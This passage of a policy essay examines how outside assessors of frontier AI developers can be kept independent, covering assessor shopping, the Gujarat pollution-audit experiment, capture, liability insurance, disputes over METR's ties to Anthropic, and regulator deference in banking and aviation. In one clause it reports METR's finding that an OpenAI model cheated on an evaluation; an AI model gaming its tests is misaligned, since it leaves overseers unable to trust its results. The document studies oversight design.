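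The EU responded with stricter rules for certifiers. Many certifiers left the market or took years to requalify, and the shortage led the EU to postpone its deadlines for recertifying older devices. A government that tightened its licensing of AI assessors could face a shortage sooner, because it would start with so few.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to prevent assessor shopping comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditors visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent their reports to the factory and the state regulator.

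This market already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a government licence, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for false reports. Each audit team could take on at most 15 factories, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Dozens of firms competed for the work.

Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken, and competition had lowered the price by rewarding auditors who skipped the work.

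Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system over two years. They studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose about half for the new system. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
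- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones, ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories that still chose their own auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

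| | Factories chose their auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that independent checks placed just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many dust readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors.

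About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping the readings from a few extremely dirty factories reduces the overall effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

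Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that Gujarat reserves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so the owners of those factories had the most to fear from accurate reports.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution rose sharply when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that payment had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors also became more accurate at a factory outside the new system when the colleges had recently checked their work there.

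Duflo and colleagues argue that random assignment, checks on auditors and higher fees depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. Without checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still accept bribes. If the fee were too low, randomly assigned auditors could not afford to do the work properly. Gujarat changed its rules in 2015 to assign auditors at random.

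### What carries over to frontier AI

If an official picks one assessor at random and the finding counts whatever it is, the developer can't select a favourable error. This mathematical argument for assignment doesn't depend on the evidence from India. The much larger effects on honesty seen in Gujarat are harder to transfer to AI, because auditors there were often inventing results. There is no evidence that assessors of AI developers do this, so assignment would have less dishonesty to remove.

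Re-checking would also be harder. A college could visit a factory ten days after the auditor, repeat the same pollutant measurement and treat the result as close to the truth. Two AI assessors can get very different results from the same model without either being careless. A regulator could still have someone rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests on the same version of the model with the same set-up. If a full audit costs $1 million and rerunning tests costs proportionally, that would add about $200,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Rerunning the tests would catch invented or careless results, but not a test that was too weak to begin with.

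The small number of AI assessors is a bigger obstacle to random assignment. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. With only three qualified AI assessors, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same one next time, and it could cultivate good relations with all three. Conflicts of interest might leave only one assessor eligible, and random assignment would then have no effect.

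With so few developers, it would be hard to learn whether a reform had worked. Suppose a government randomly put two of five developers into a new system, and those two received the most accurate assessments. There are ten ways to choose two developers from five, so this would happen by chance one time in ten. A regulator might learn more by randomising individual models or tests.

Factories also had good reason to believe the state would act on an honest report, because about one in ten had had its water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. A developer has less reason to change its behaviour if the official who receives the finding cannot stop a release.

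### Assigning the assessor

Anthropic now supports a form of assignment. In June 2026 it warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning (Anthropic, 2026). Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. The ratings would preserve some competition, because evaluators would have to do good work to get more of it. But the proposal includes assignment only as an option. Its basic requirement is that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator.

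Random assignment has drawbacks. A draw from the whole list might send a cybersecurity firm to judge biological risks, so officials would need a separate list for each subject, and some lists might have only one or two names. Every assessor on a list would have to meet each developer's security requirements before the draw, or the assessment would start late. Developers would also lose the benefit of working with assessors who already know their systems.

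One compromise is to draw the assessor at random but let the developer reject one candidate first. Suppose three assessors miss 10%, 20% and 30% of unacceptable models. A random draw gives an average miss rate of 20%. If the developer can reject the strictest assessor, the average rises to 25%, halfway to the 30% it could get by choosing freely. It would be safer to require a specific reason for the rejection, such as a conflict of interest, and let an official decide whether to accept it.

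Even if assessors are paid from a common fund, someone other than the developer still needs to assign them. The non-profit AVERI took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and its head, Miles Brundage, has mentioned pooled industry funding as a way to pay for audits on a larger scale. But a developer can also shop among assessors it does not pay. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where central payment without random assignment would have left factories free to look for a favourable auditor.

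Governments have been reluctant to take this choice away from companies. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that requirement out of its 2002 accounting reforms. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system for assigning credit rating agencies to complex bonds, but the SEC never created one.

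### Registering every assessment before it starts

A regulator could let a developer choose its assessor but require it to register each assessment in advance. The developer would name the assessor, the model version and the question, and later record how the assessment ended. If the developer then published the most favorable of five findings, the regulator would know and could correct for the expected bias of 1.16 standard deviations.

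Medicine offers some evidence that registration matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

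EU law already applies a similar idea to medical devices. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment. It must tell a new certifier about any earlier application that it withdrew or that another certifier refused, and certifiers must inform one another when a manufacturer withdraws. These rules make it harder for a manufacturer to collect several opinions quietly, but it can still choose a lenient certifier from the start.

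Registration costs little money and needs no additional assessors, so it suits a field with very few of them. The main difficulty is that a public entry could reveal an unreleased model to competitors, though the regulator could keep entries confidential until release. The regulator would also have to define "assessment" broadly. Otherwise a developer could call the first attempt an informal consultation and register it only if the result looked promising. But a very broad definition could discourage developers from asking for help early, when problems are easier to fix. A sensible rule might exempt advice on how to design safeguards but cover any test of whether they work.

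### Publishing every finding

Knowing how many assessments took place is less useful than seeing all the results. In the example with five assessors, the average of all five scores has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations. A regulator that saw only the lowest score and corrected it for the expected bias would still have an error of about 0.67, which is only slightly more precise than an average of two scores.

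Full publication has dangers that registration avoids. A report on biological risks could help someone build a weapon, and one on security could help a thief. Anthropic proposes that evaluators keep confidential information secret but otherwise be generally free to publish, including any concerns about how the developer treated them. A regulator could receive every complete report while the public received the overall judgment and the main reasons.

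Developers might also respond to a duty to publish by commissioning fewer assessments. At present, an extra assessment can help a developer and need not hurt it, because the developer can withhold a bad result. If every result became public, a developer with one good result would have little reason to risk a second assessment. Any duty to publish should therefore come with a minimum number of assessments, or the public could end up with less information than before.

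### Explaining a change of assessor

American public companies must announce a change of auditor within four business days. They must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreements with it from the previous two years. The departing auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI regulator could copy this rule at almost no cost, and could also require the departing assessor to pass its unresolved concerns to the next one.

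Without the letter, companies can give a bland reason, such as cost. The letter would be less effective in a small field, where an assessor may hope to work for the developer again and so decide not to complain. A confidential interview with the regulator would reduce that problem.

The rule also doesn't affect the developer's first choice of assessor, and it may encourage a developer to keep a lenient one too long, since keeping an assessor requires no explanation. A limit on how long an assessor can serve would eventually force a change, but Gujarat had a three-year limit before the experiment, and its factories just hired another lenient auditor.

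## Capture through money, staff and politics

Random assignment stops a developer from choosing a lenient assessor, but an assessor may still become lenient because it depends on the developer for money, jobs or access. This is one form of capture, which happens when an overseer's judgment shifts towards the interests of those it oversees, or of others with power over it. Capture can happen without a bribe, as when an evaluator who hopes to work at an AI company next year softens a report without noticing.

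A developer with five overseers seems to need to capture all five, and whether that is harder than capturing one depends on what they have in common.

### Dividing what each regulator knows

In many economic models of capture, a regulator discovers something that a company wants to hide, and the company offers the regulator a share of the profits from hiding it. To keep the regulator honest, the government has to make reporting worth more to the regulator than the company would pay for silence. Laffont and Martimort (1999) showed in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that dividing the work among several self-interested regulators can make such deals easier to prevent.

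Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by releasing a model that has weak safeguards and poor security. A report of either problem would block the release. If a single overseer knows about both, the developer could pay that overseer up to $100 million to stay silent, so the government would have to offer more than that for an honest report.

Now suppose one overseer knows only about the safeguards and another only about the security. A report from either makes the other's silence worthless, so each has less to sell. If the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the second will report, the first one's silence is worth at most $20 million. The same is true the other way round, so the government could keep both honest for a little over $40 million.

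Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, point out that the government has to adjust its rewards to get this benefit. If it merely adds corruptible officials, each may demand a separate payment, and together they may take more than a single official would have.

Aubert and Laffont say the argument's major weakness is its assumption that the regulators do not collude with one another. Two overseers who collude perfectly are equivalent to one. The government can make collusion harder by controlling what each overseer knows, because overseers who don't know what the others have found will struggle to agree on a price for joint silence.

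They also warn against having regulators supervise each other, because this makes it easy to trade favours. In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Competition might make them strict reviewers, but a company that expects a rival to examine its next model also has a reason to go easy on the rival's current one.

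A related argument by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole supports giving two overseers opposite jobs. If officials can reward an investigator only according to the final decision, an investigator who has found evidence for blocking a model has no reason to look for evidence that it is safe. A regulator could instead pay one assessor to find dangers and another to find evidence of safety. This also works only if the assessors don't collude.

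These results come from theoretical models of utilities and other regulated firms, and other models lead to different conclusions. Aubert and Laffont quote a warning that generalisations about capture are "hazardous on the basis of theory alone".

### When every overseer depends on the same company

Laffont and Martimort's argument also requires each overseer to have its own information. If all of them rely on documents and access that the developer supplies, the developer can hide a problem from everyone without paying anyone for silence.

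A shared dependence also limits how much protection additional overseers provide. Suppose any one of five overseers can block a release, and each has an independent 10% chance of being captured. The chance that all five are captured is then 1 in 100,000. But if there is also a 5% chance that something they share, such as a funder, captures all of them together, that chance rises to at least 5%, and adding more overseers can't bring it below 5%.

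Many AI assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Donations let assessors avoid direct payment from these companies, but they come from a small set of funders. METR relies on donations but also uses free access and computing credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon for its own research. If a company withdrew these, it would damage METR's other work as well as its assessments of that company.

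### Paying regulators for catching violations

A government could try to outweigh these influences by paying private regulators to do good work. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled two ways of paying them and found that the more obvious one fails.

Their model begins with two AI companies racing for a large prize. In the main example, a company that skips safety work develops its system 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, in which case it gets nothing. If the prize is worth 100 to a company that wins at the safe speed, the expected payoffs without effective regulation are:

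- If both companies are safe, each gets 49, which is half the prize minus a safety cost of 1.
- If only one is safe, the unsafe company gets 60 (100 × 1.5 × 0.4), and the safe one loses the race.
- If both are unsafe, each gets 30.

Both companies would be better off if both were safe, but each is tempted to cut corners. A good regulator can remove the temptation. It catches 60% of unsafe companies and slows them to half the safe speed, which reduces the payoff from being the only one to cut corners from 60 to 44, below the 49 from staying safe.

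But good regulation costs more. The regulator first chooses whether to invest in skilled staff and tools, at a cost of 1, or to save the money and catch nobody. The companies see this choice and then decide how to behave. Some follow a conditional strategy and act safely only if their regulator is good.

Under a "bounty" scheme, the government pays the regulator only for catching unsafe companies. Under a "vigilant" scheme, it always pays the regulator, but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, the regulator's profits are:

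| What the companies do | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty never makes good regulation profitable in this example, and a larger one would not solve the problem. With a bounty of 2, a good regulator would earn a profit of 0.2 if every company were unsafe. But companies would notice the good regulator and start behaving safely. With nobody to catch, it would earn no bounties and lose 1. It would then stop investing, and the companies could go back to behaving unsafely.

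Vigilant payments avoid this because the regulator earns money while companies behave well. When companies follow the conditional strategy, a good regulator earns 0.2 and a poor one earns nothing, because the poor one misses violations and must return the payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good regulation.

Even within the model, regulators may become complacent under the scheme and unsafe behaviour may return, because when companies are always safe, a poor regulator makes 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers, many but not all regulators stayed good.

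A much larger payment would keep more regulators good, but Bova and colleagues warn that it could slow companies down when the risk is low and society would benefit from faster progress. This concern matters less if a disaster would mostly harm people outside the companies.

The most demanding assumption is that the government discovers every miss. If it discovered only a fraction *q* of them, a poor regulator facing conditional companies would keep its payment after any miss the government failed to notice. The payment would then have to exceed 1/*q* times the extra cost of good regulation. With a payment of 1.2 times the extra cost, the government must discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovers one in ten, the payment must be more than ten times the extra cost. For catastrophic risks, officials may not learn of a miss until the disaster happens.

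Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need their own ability to monitor AI companies. Their model leaves out capture, but they acknowledge that a company racing for a large prize might offer a regulator more than the government does. They expect a market with many regulators to make such deals harder, but frontier AI has only a few assessors.

The distinction is still useful for existing proposals. The FRONTIER Act's rule that an IVO loses its licence after certain misses resembles the vigilant scheme, since the IVO keeps earning fees until officials discover a failure. A public ranking of evaluators by how many dangers they find would act more like a bounty, but it would also tempt evaluators to exaggerate, especially once developers had fixed the obvious problems.

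### Making the assessor pay for its mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed mandatory liability insurance in the AI Frontiers essay that criticised letting developers hire their own verifiers. Each developer would have to buy insurance for the harm it causes to others, and the insurer would act as the assessor. This would rely less on the government to discover problems the assessor missed, because victims' claims would expose some of them.

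An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk, and loses the customer to a competitor if it overestimates it. The insurer could hire the same experts as an IVO, monitor the developer throughout the policy and require repairs as a condition of coverage. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, which requires less technical knowledge than judging whether a model is safe. Insurance would leave the developer liable, unlike schemes in which a certificate protects it from lawsuits.

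Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which supporters of IVOs also cite. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was dangerous because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, and Weil argues that this works because their customers want products that won't hurt them. But an AI system may harm people who never bought or used it.

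The most serious objection is that some losses are too large to insure. Suppose an insurer can pay at most $20 billion, and a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $20 million, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. The premium would therefore reflect about 1% of the risk. Weil accepts that for extreme catastrophes an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor.

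Weil proposes several ways to cover more of this gap:

- All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do.
- The government could pay some losses above what private insurers can afford.
- Courts could impose large damages after near misses.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that shared liability would give developers a reason to monitor one another and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as large American law firms have done. But Aubert and Laffont warn that mutual supervision can make collusion easier.

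Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure risks the private market can't cover. Developers above a computing threshold would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute would be easier to measure than danger, but if the fee depended only on it, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for runs of equal effective compute.

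Insurers also have little data on AI disasters. Weil replies that they covered the first satellites and nuclear reactors without a history of losses, charging more where they were uncertain. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers of businesses using AI can't see which models those businesses run or whether their claimed safety controls exist. The market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers learned to price the risk without doing much to reduce it.

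Insurers disagree about whether to enter this market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, but AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports. Compulsory insurance would create demand but could not force a cautious insurer to offer coverage developers could afford.

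Insurers could also compete on leniency, since the developer would still choose among them. An insurer that asks few questions and charges little may win business now and face claims only years later. It would eventually lose money by being lenient about common harms, but it would not bear the full losses from a catastrophe beyond its means, so insurers could compete to ignore the risks that most concern AI regulators. Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and wants the government to keep overseeing the largest risks.

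### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, naming METR as an example and comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Bank supervisors have legal powers and do not need the bank's permission to stay.

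Part of the evidence came from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That answers the charge that Christiano was on the board during the investigation, but not the broader concern about social ties.

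METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a finding, but it doesn't make the finding more accurate. METR's published work offers some evidence of independence, including unwelcome findings about an OpenAI model that cheated and a disagreement with Anthropic over its early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the reports would have been harsher without the conflicts of interest.

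The criticism extends to other evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and found people who had moved between its members or joined them from AI companies. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member, Guidelight, had worked at OpenAI. If several such organisations assess the same developer, their ties to one another make them less separate than Laffont and Martimort's argument requires.

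The Forum has a written standard for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, it has several gaps:

- Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- It is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

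Tighter rules could fix the first three. The fourth is harder to fix, because any evaluator that needs the developer's permission to return has a reason to avoid offending it. A law that guaranteed access, as the FRONTIER Act would for IVOs, would largely remove that reason.

Some White House officials and AI executives also distrust the existing evaluators, whom they consider too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out individuals at METR and elsewhere for ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. Closeness to developers might make an evaluator lenient, while a strong prior belief in catastrophe might make it strict.

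The White House has favoured letting the industry police itself. One official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and could slow down their own models if they thought the situation dire. Self-policing would avoid relying on distrusted evaluators, but the companies have a much larger financial interest in the result than METR does. Large contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems and might have fewer personal ties to the developers, though a contractor that wants the developers' business would have a financial tie to them.

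AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. A rule that excluded everyone with a past job, friend or relative at any AI company might leave too few people to do the work. A regulator could instead bar evaluators only from assessing companies they have close ties to, and require a waiting period before they take a job with a company they have assessed. It could also ensure that a developer's evaluators don't all have ties to it. Someone who used to work at Anthropic may be a good choice to examine Google DeepMind, although hostility towards a former competitor can distort judgment.

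### Political pressure on public overseers

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they depend on politicians for their budgets, leaders and instructions. Some political control is legitimate in a democracy, but officials may change a technical finding, or discourage staff from reporting it, because it is politically inconvenient.

Governments have openly changed what their institutes examine. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI, whose duties included testing models for national security risks and guarding American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Elected governments are entitled to set such priorities, but an institute that defends American companies abroad may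 find it awkward to report that one of their models is dangerous.

In November 2026, sources told the Associated Press that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). This doesn't prove that anyone altered a finding, and the White House has an ordinary interest in knowing about dangerous models. But if instructions are informal, Congress and the public may be unable to tell whether White House officials asked for information or for a different conclusion.

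Political pressure can also make a government harsher towards a company. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to assure it that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Two courts reached opposite results on two such designations, made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, according to The Next Web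 (2026), and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon was acting as a customer, and the designations were not findings about whether Claude was safe to release. A military has good reason to worry about a supplier that could restrict a system it relies on, and a company has good reason to fear punishment for stating limits on how others may use its products. The dispute matters for oversight because the same government asks Anthropic to share unreleased models with government testers. A developer in that position may reveal less, and the public may suspect that politics influenced the result whether its next model passes or fails.

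Several overseers can reduce this problem if they answer to different politicians. In *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, Estache and Martimort recommend viewing a government as many bodies, each with its own constituency and powers. By that standard, the two main federal offices in the FRONTIER Act are not very separate, because the Under Secretary and the Commerce Secretary both serve the President. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and state attorneys general do not serve the President, but they have political interests of their own. An attorney general may win votes by suing an unpopular company, and a foreign government may want to help its own developers. These interests often differ from the President's, so it would be harder for one administration to get the same false finding from all of them.

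## When one overseer relies on another

Overseers who answer to different governments can correct one another only if each reaches its own finding. Often one overseer defers to another, which means it accepts the other's finding instead of doing its own examination. Deference saves time and money, but the overseer that defers also adopts any mistakes in the finding.

### Three forms of deference

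A government can accept another country's approval by law. The developer then doesn't need to prove the same thing twice, and the second government doesn't need to pay for another examination. But if several governments accept one another's approvals, the developer needs only one and will look for the easiest, so the most lenient country's standard applies in all of them. If the developer can also try another country after a refusal, the result is the same as under the one-approval rule, which lets through more unacceptable models than any single regulator would.

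A group of jurisdictions can instead let one lead regulator make decisions that bind the rest, broadly as the EU does for data protection. One investigation replaces many, and the company deals with a single office. However, if the lead is the regulator where the company has its headquarters, the company can choose its regulator by choosing where to base itself. The other regulators then have to accept both the lead's standard and how quickly it works.

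Deference can also be informal. Officials who know that a respected institute has already tested a model may decide to spend their time on something else. This may be sensible for a busy office, but the public sees two approvals when only one body has really examined the model. The experiments on pairs of inspectors suggest that inspectors may also slacken without deciding to. The effective standard is then set by whoever examines the model first, and the developer often controls the order.

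### What happened when bank supervisors took turns

The best measurements of deference come from American banking. Federal and state supervisors generally used to oversee each state-chartered bank together. A 1994 law allowed federal agencies to accept a state examination in place of their own, mainly to reduce the burden on banks. The two then began to alternate, usually every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones.

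*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation, whose timing the banks did not choose, to compare how strict the supervisors were between 1996 and 2010.

Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal supervisors made most of the downgrades, and an even larger share of the serious ones:

| Change in a bank's rating | Share by federal supervisors | Share by state supervisors |
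|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most discretion. State supervisors also reversed some federal downgrades, so the average bank's rating tended to worsen after a federal examination and improve after a state one.

Banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits after a federal examination than after one by the other supervisor, but their lending grew at the same rate. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, so the gap in strictness between the two supervisors may be larger than the gap in their ratings.

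The more lenient a state's supervisors were compared with federal ones, the more of its banks tended to fail. This doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures, because a weak local economy could lead to both lenient supervision and bank failures. The evidence from individual banks is more persuasive. A bank with a one-standard-deviation larger gap between its past federal and state ratings was about 40% more likely to end up with a rating of 4 or 5. That result held after Agarwal and colleagues accounted for the bank's average past rating and for how much its supervisors disagreed in either direction.

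They also tested the effect of deference directly, by comparing changes at state-chartered banks after the rotation began against changes at similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same. The state-chartered banks received better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as more lenient supervision, assuming that the stricter federal view had prevailed when both supervisors were present.

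### Why the state supervisors were more lenient

Local economic conditions had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its supervisors and the federal ones was about 50% wider. State officials apparently went easier on banks when a closure would have hurt most. A government that hosts a large AI developer could have a similar motive. A foreign regulator that defers to it would then be accepting leniency meant to protect jobs in another country.

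States that spent more of their budget on training, or whose examiners had more experience, were also closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the banks' assets made no clear difference.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that corruption explained leniency. Measures of a state's corruption did not predict leniency, and fewer examiners in lenient states later took jobs in finance. In a 2012 draft, they had attributed some of the differences to capture by the industry.

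The evidence on job offers is hard to interpret because the study also uses its measure, the share of examiners who moved into finance, as a sign of skill. Skilled examiners may be both stricter and more likely to be hired, which could hide any leniency by examiners hoping for a job. State supervisors, who charge banks fees, were also especially lenient towards larger banks. The higher fees these banks pay may explain this, but so may their larger workforces and greater complexity.

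### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities defer to one another because examining a new airliner is very expensive. Under a 2011 agreement, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to examine American aircraft. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that the agreement had progressively reduced EASA's involvement in aircraft the FAA approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

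EASA examined parts of the 737 MAX before accepting it in March 2017. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that the agency's team concentrated on the main new features that others had pointed out, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and on differences between American and European rules. The aircraft also had a new software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically in response to a single faulty sensor. EASA says nobody had adequately flagged MCAS to it as either new or critical.

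A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to the fault, and EASA adopted it the same day. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed with 157 people on board. China's regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft on March 11, while the FAA announced that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS. EASA suspended flights on March 12. The FAA knew the aircraft best but was among the last of these authorities to ground it, on March 13, the same day as Canada.

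EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review. It went well beyond MCAS to the rest of the flight control system, using its own pilots in simulators and test flights. Claims Journal (2021) reports that the breadth of the review irritated Boeing and some American officials. It found several problems that fixing MCAS alone would have left in place:

- A failure in one bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down, without a command from the pilots.
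- The procedure for unreliable speed readings gave pilots too much to do at once.
- Boeing had not done suitable tests of how sensor failures affected certain high-precision approaches, so EASA banned those approaches for the 737 MAX.
- Boeing's documents did not justify the assumption that pilots would recognise certain autopilot failures within half a second. EASA assumed a full second and restricted use of the autopilot at low altitude accordingly.

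EASA had a reason to emphasise its independence after such a failure, and some of the blame it places on Boeing also excuses EASA. Too much deference was not the only cause, since EASA's original work had included the rules on wiring and the wiring problem still remained until the later review. Even that review was not wholly independent, because EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests for one failure case when the pandemic limited access to Boeing's simulator. EASA disclosed this and planned to finish the work later.

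The MCAS failure is especially relevant to AI because of how EASA decided what to examine. An AI institute might likewise accept most of another institute's work and test only the abilities the developer describes as new. It would then miss a dangerous ability the developer had not recognised, which is the kind of problem an outside assessor should look for.

The FAA and EASA kept cooperating after the crashes. Shepardson reported for Reuters in 2026 that their relations had improved and that they were preparing an agreement to share data.

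### Equivalence and preemption in AI law

AI laws so far use formal deference mainly for incident reports. California's SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, lets a state office designate a federal rule whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

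Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a similar provision in New York's amended RAISE Act, but developers that use it must also send the state copies of their federal reports. California may designate a federal rule that doesn't require a report to the state, so its officials might know less about an incident than New York's. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

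The two states may also disagree about which federal rules are good enough. The Great American AI Act, the broad draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have given developers 15 days to report most serious incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this matches California's deadline, while New York allows only 72 hours. California could easily accept the federal deadline as equivalent to its own, but New York would have good reason to refuse.

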